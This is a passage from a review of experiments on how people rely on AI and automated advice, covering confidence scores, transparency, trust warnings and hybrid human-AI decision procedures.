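The two percentages have different bases. The 3.9% is out of 998 cases in which the team was wrong at first and an AI offered the right answer. The 1.7% is out of 666 cases in which the team was right at first. The two counts add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the paper reports, so the exact bases are uncertain. In most of the 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with the team's correct answer, so the team had little reason to change it. The next table separates these cases from the rest.

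| Situation | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| An AI agreed with the team | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| No AI agreed with the team | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |
| No AI agreed, but the team was confident | 8.3% of 157 | 8.9% of 56 |

The study gives little reason to think that these players were strongly inclined either to give up right answers or to keep wrong ones. When no AI agreed with them, teams gave up right answers far more often than they kept wrong ones, the reverse of the overall result. But this comparison is also misleading, because in 820 of the 998 cases the team was unsure of its first answer or had none, so it had nothing to lose by accepting help. Among teams that were confident when no AI agreed with them, the two error rates are almost the same. These rates are based on about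 13 and 5 errors respectively, so they could easily differ in a larger tournament.

Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, because teams kept a wrong answer when one AI supported it, even though the other AI was right. But keeping an answer that one AI supported was a good policy. Their figures imply at least 183 cases in which the team and one AI were right and the other AI was wrong, against 31 in which the team and one AI were wrong and the other AI was right. A team that always kept its answer in these cases would have been right about 86% of the time. The mistakes in the 31 cases therefore look more like the result of following a sensible rule than a sign of bias.

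The information that came with the advice was often a poor guide to whether it was right. When teams chose between conflicting answers by comparing the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only slightly more than half the time. Teams also tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, though both features were only weakly related to whether the answer was correct. The AI's understanding of the question was a better indicator, but it had little connection with the teams' choices.

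### Why the results differ

The quality of the aid explains part of the conflict. Suppose someone accepts 45% of wrong contrary advice and 89% of right contrary advice, as the person with the best cutoffs does. In an experiment where the aid is always wrong, this person over-relies in 45% of disagreements and cannot under-rely. In one where the aid is always right, the same habits produce an under-reliance rate of 11% and no over-reliance. Two researchers could observe this person and reach opposite conclusions. (Over a long experiment, people who learn the outcomes would adjust their habits.)

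The person's skill and the task's difficulty also matter, because people need evidence of their own to recognise wrong advice. The next table shows the results for people of different ability who make the best possible use of a 90%-reliable aid. It assumes that base rates are equal, that both kinds of error are equally serious, and that the person's errors are independent of the aid's.

| Person's d′ | Correct without the aid | Wrong contrary advice accepted | Right contrary advice rejected |
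|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 94% | 1% |
| 2 | 84% | 45% | 11% |
| 3 | 93% | 17% | 19% |

A novice, or an expert with a very hard task, should accept nearly all advice and will therefore accept nearly all the wrong advice too. A highly skilled person should reject advice more often and will sometimes reject right advice. Gor and colleagues found that weak teams tended to over-rely on advice and strong teams to under-rely on it, and they attribute the strong teams' errors to overconfidence. Judging by the table, some such difference would appear even if every team used the advice perfectly. People know the film details only 27.5% of the time, which puts that task near the top of the table, so their high acceptance of wrong advice is less surprising than it would be in an easy task.

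People follow advice sometimes more and sometimes less than this ideal. They use highly reliable aids too little. In the face experiment, they changed their judgements too much when advice contradicted a confident judgement and too little when they were unsure.

Seeing an aid's errors also affects whether people follow its advice. The film experiments gave participants no feedback on answers, so they had no easy way to discover that the AI was unreliable. Without such feedback, participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues did not learn to resist a bad chat assistant either. The algorithm aversion experiments showed participants every forecasting error, which gave them repeated reasons for doubt.

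In the quizbowl tournaments, AIs advised their teams and could also answer some questions on their own, unless the team muted them after an error or for another reason. After the opening words of a question, about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI for the rest of the game. Compared with the best possible timing, teams muted an AI too late in 73% of cases, often after it had lost them points, and too early in 18%.

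The robot experiments do not fit this pattern as easily. The students had seen the robot get lost twice, and finding an exit was easy, yet most of them followed it. Fear and time pressure may have kept them from using what they knew. They may also have thought two wrong turns were too minor to matter in an emergency. Comparing these results with those from a robot that had made no mistakes, and with those from a calm version of the same walk, would help separate these explanations.

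## What brings reliance closer to reliability?

Designers have tried to improve people's use of aids by showing how likely the aid is to be right, explaining its reasoning, and warning people whose trust seems misplaced. A remedy that only raises trust may make people accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Raees and Papangelis cite a stricter standard, under which people rely on an aid appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. A good remedy therefore makes people accept right advice more often, reject wrong advice more often, or both, without offsetting a gain in one with an equal loss in the other.

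A measure of "appropriate reliance" can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI combined several kinds of data and was right in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only its overall recommendation. Others also saw what each kind of data suggested, an explanation, or both. Appropriate reliance, the share of trials in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the recommendation alone to 66.9% with both additions. But participants were no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. They accepted more advice, which raises the score whenever most advice is right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

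### Which probability to display

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of telling people how accurate an automated detector is. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while the detector looked for people in images from simulated drones. The students had to leave the tracking display to check the images themselves. Each completed 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one, and 30% of trials contained a threat. One group was told each detector's overall reliability, a second its predictive values, and a third its hit rate and correct rejection rate.

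| | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 74% | 90% |
| Alarms that were correct | 54% | 78% |
| Silences that were correct | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 87% | 93% |
| Correct rejection rate | 69% | 89% |

The choice of number strongly affected how often students accepted the detector's silence without checking the images. The scores in the next table combine both tasks, with a maximum of 15 points per trial.

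| Information displayed | Silences accepted unchecked (weaker / stronger detector) | Average score (weaker / stronger detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Overall reliability | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

Students who saw the hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two groups. These rates are easy to misread. A student who saw that the weaker detector had a 69% correct rejection rate may have thought that 69% of its silences were correct, when 92% were. Calculating the correct figure requires Bayes' rule and the base rate, which the students were not given.

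Students given the better numbers made fewer unnecessary checks, which left them more time for tracking. Threat detection accuracy, trust and responses to alarms did not differ significantly between the groups.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of acceptance, so someone whose detector is right in 92% of its silences should leave 92% of them unchecked. This is probability matching, but if nothing distinguishes one silence from another, checking is worth the time either in all of them or in none. The scores are therefore better evidence of a benefit than how closely the acceptance rate matches the predictive value. Every group in the experiment was also given a probability, so the results show which probabilities work better, but not whether giving any of them is better than giving none.

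According to Du and colleagues, earlier studies conflict partly because they displayed different numbers. Disclosing overall reliability or predictive values had usually helped, while disclosing hit rates had not. There are exceptions, including a sonar experiment they cite in which displaying how likely a target was did not improve detection.

### Confidence in each recommendation

A separate confidence score for each recommendation might show which ones are most likely to be wrong, which a single figure for an aid's whole record cannot do. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites McGuirl and Sarter's experiment with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft as evidence that continually updated confidence information improves trust calibration and team performance. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) point out in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*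 that these pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested confidence labels with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, a label described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned in training that the labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the aid was right at exactly those rates.

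| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% |
| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |

The labels influenced individual decisions but had no significant overall effect. Signal detection theory suggests that they could have improved accuracy only slightly. The students could tell right recommendations from wrong ones with a d′ of about 2. At that sensitivity, someone who uses the best cutoff is right 87.3% of the time without labels and 88.8% with them. The students also moved their cutoff between the two labels only about a third as far as they should have.

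A confidence score is even less useful if the person already finds the same cases difficult. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about, so they had no better answer of their own. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

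Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested numerical confidence scores in a simulated navigation task. Fifty-six students steered a ship to avoid another vessel. In 32 of 40 scenarios, an aid recommended a left or right turn, and it was correct in 24 of these. Half the students saw a confidence score with each recommendation.

| | With confidence scores | Without | Effect size (d) |
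|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76.2% | 74.5% | 0.15 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60.6% | 51.3% | 0.29 |
| Trust rating (out of 10) | 7.2 | 8.1 | 0.38 |

None of these differences was significant. Pharmer and colleagues also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are with and without a real effect. For right advice, the data were about three times as probable if the scores had no effect as if they had one. For wrong advice, they were only about twice as probable, so the scores may still have made students accept more wrong advice.

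The scores also varied less than the aid's accuracy. They ranged from 65% to 69% on the hardest problems, where the aid was right 58% of the time, and from 75% to 80% on the easiest, where it was always right. Students may also have recognised the hard problems without help. Averaged over both groups, they accepted 64% of the advice on the hardest problems and 81% on the easiest.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

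Showing people more of how an aid reached its recommendation could help them check it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people, who each completed 120 vehicle missions. With medium transparency, people saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. With high transparency, they also saw which conditions the aid had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so they could spot a missing or miscalculated item.

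The aid was 65% reliable for half of the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. Gegoff and colleagues counted a recommendation as reliable only if it was correct and the information behind it was accurate, so recommendations were correct somewhat more often than these percentages.

High transparency raised the hit rate, a measure of correctly accepted advice, from 88% to 94%. It accounted for 13% of the variation in hit rates that the experiment's other factors left unexplained, a fairly large effect. It also reduced the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. With medium transparency, people had a much lower hit rate with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid (d = 1.06), but with high transparency the difference was not significant.

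Higher transparency did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. With the 90% aid, they rejected 65% of the wrong advice under high transparency and 67% under medium transparency. Transparency did not affect trust either, although people trusted the 90% aid more than the 65% aid.

The scoring may partly explain the gain in hits. To score a hit, a person had to accept a correct recommendation and also judge whether the information behind it was accurate, and the detailed display made that judgement easier. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also varied transparency and found a similar pattern in an experiment where people only had to choose the right vehicle. More transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from about 86% to 91%, while rejection of wrong advice barely changed (72% and 73%).

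In that experiment, people became better at telling right advice from wrong, with d′ rising from 1.81 to 2.15. They also became more willing to agree, as their average cutoff moved from −0.25 to −0.39. If the cutoff had stayed at −0.25, the higher sensitivity would have raised rejection of wrong advice by about five percentage points. The shift brought people closer to the best cutoff for a task where 75% of advice is right and both errors are equally bad, which is about −0.5 at this sensitivity. But in a job where accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice, the same shift could do harm.

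Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with this kind of task, all from their own group. Greater transparency increased sensitivity and led people to accept right advice more often, but not to reject wrong advice more often. They also tested whether people would study the detailed display more carefully if they had chosen to see it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 people, participants chose the detailed display on only 39% and 43% of missions, and having the choice did not improve their decisions.

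An explanation before the task may also help by removing a specific reason for distrust. Navigation rules generally favour turning right to pass behind another ship, and students using an earlier version of the ship aid often rejected its advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues added the rules to the aid's calculations and told 72 new students about this before they started. These students accepted 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They accepted 68% of wrong recommendations, compared with 85% earlier.

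Both changes are improvements, but the explanation may not have caused them, because the comparison is between two separate studies and the aid's calculations changed along with the instructions. The students still accepted incorrect advice about turning (68%) almost as often as correct advice (72%). Pharmer and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the ships kept a safer distance than before.

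Written explanations from AI systems have similar limits. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which explanations led people to accept correct recommendations more often, but not to reject incorrect ones more often. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants became more confident in an AI's answers when its explanations were longer, but no better at recognising which answers were right.

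An explanation's content may matter more than its length. In the quizbowl tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they provide weak support.

### Warning people about misplaced trust

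An aid could also compare a person's trust with its own record and warn them when the two do not match. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, tested such feedback in the vehicle task. When participants' trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. Each participant worked with both low and high transparency, but only some received the feedback.

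The feedback did not make people use the aid's advice more accurately, and it did not increase the benefit of transparency. Transparency again improved accuracy and decision time, reduced workload and raised trust.

One possible reason is that a warning about someone's general level of trust does not show them whether the current recommendation is wrong. Being told to look harder may do little for a person who cannot find the aid's errors. Participants may also have already known most of what was in the warning. In closely related experiments from the same university, participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right.

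Some designs make people think about a problem before they can accept advice, an approach called *cognitive forcing*. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that this can reduce over-reliance but takes extra effort.

### Combining independent judgements

All these remedies leave one person to decide whether to accept the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *hybrid confirmation tree*, which avoids this decision. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that person's judgement is final.

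The result is the majority view of two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two judgements differ. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent,

accuracy = h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right at first, and where only the AI is right at first. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, the procedure would be right in 86% of cases.

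Berger and colleagues tested this procedure by reanalysing ten existing datasets, not in a live trial. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI advice, applied the rule, and compared the results with those of people who had received advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

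The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person did so only 47%. People and the AI evidently tended to find the same cases difficult, so their errors were not independent.

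The next table applies these rates to 100 typical cases and adds the result of always siding with the AI.

| Disagreements per 100 cases | Right after AI advice | Right after a second independent judgement | Right if the AI always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (21 cases) | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| AI wrong (13 cases) | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total (34 cases) | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

By this calculation, the procedure adds 3.5 correct decisions per 100 cases, close to the pooled estimate. Most of the gain comes from siding with the AI more often. Right AI answers prevail 71% of the time, up from 34%, and wrong ones 53%, up from 20%, so the gap between them widens only slightly, from 14 points to 18. On these averages, letting the AI settle every disagreement would work just as well. But results differ between datasets, and the procedure also ensures that at least one person has independently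 reached every final answer.

The main drawback is that the procedure required a second person in 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison does not show whether a second opinion would have helped people with ordinary AI advice just as much. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior experts as tiebreakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. People did worse than with ordinary advice when their tiebreaker was among the least accurate third. The procedure would also be impractical for a pilot or a ship's navigator who has only seconds to act and no independent colleague.

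The procedure also fails when people can barely do the task. In one dataset, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time on their own, so a second person's judgement was little better than a coin toss. The AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its accuracy did 6 percentage points better than the procedure, and accepting every answer from the AI would have been better still.
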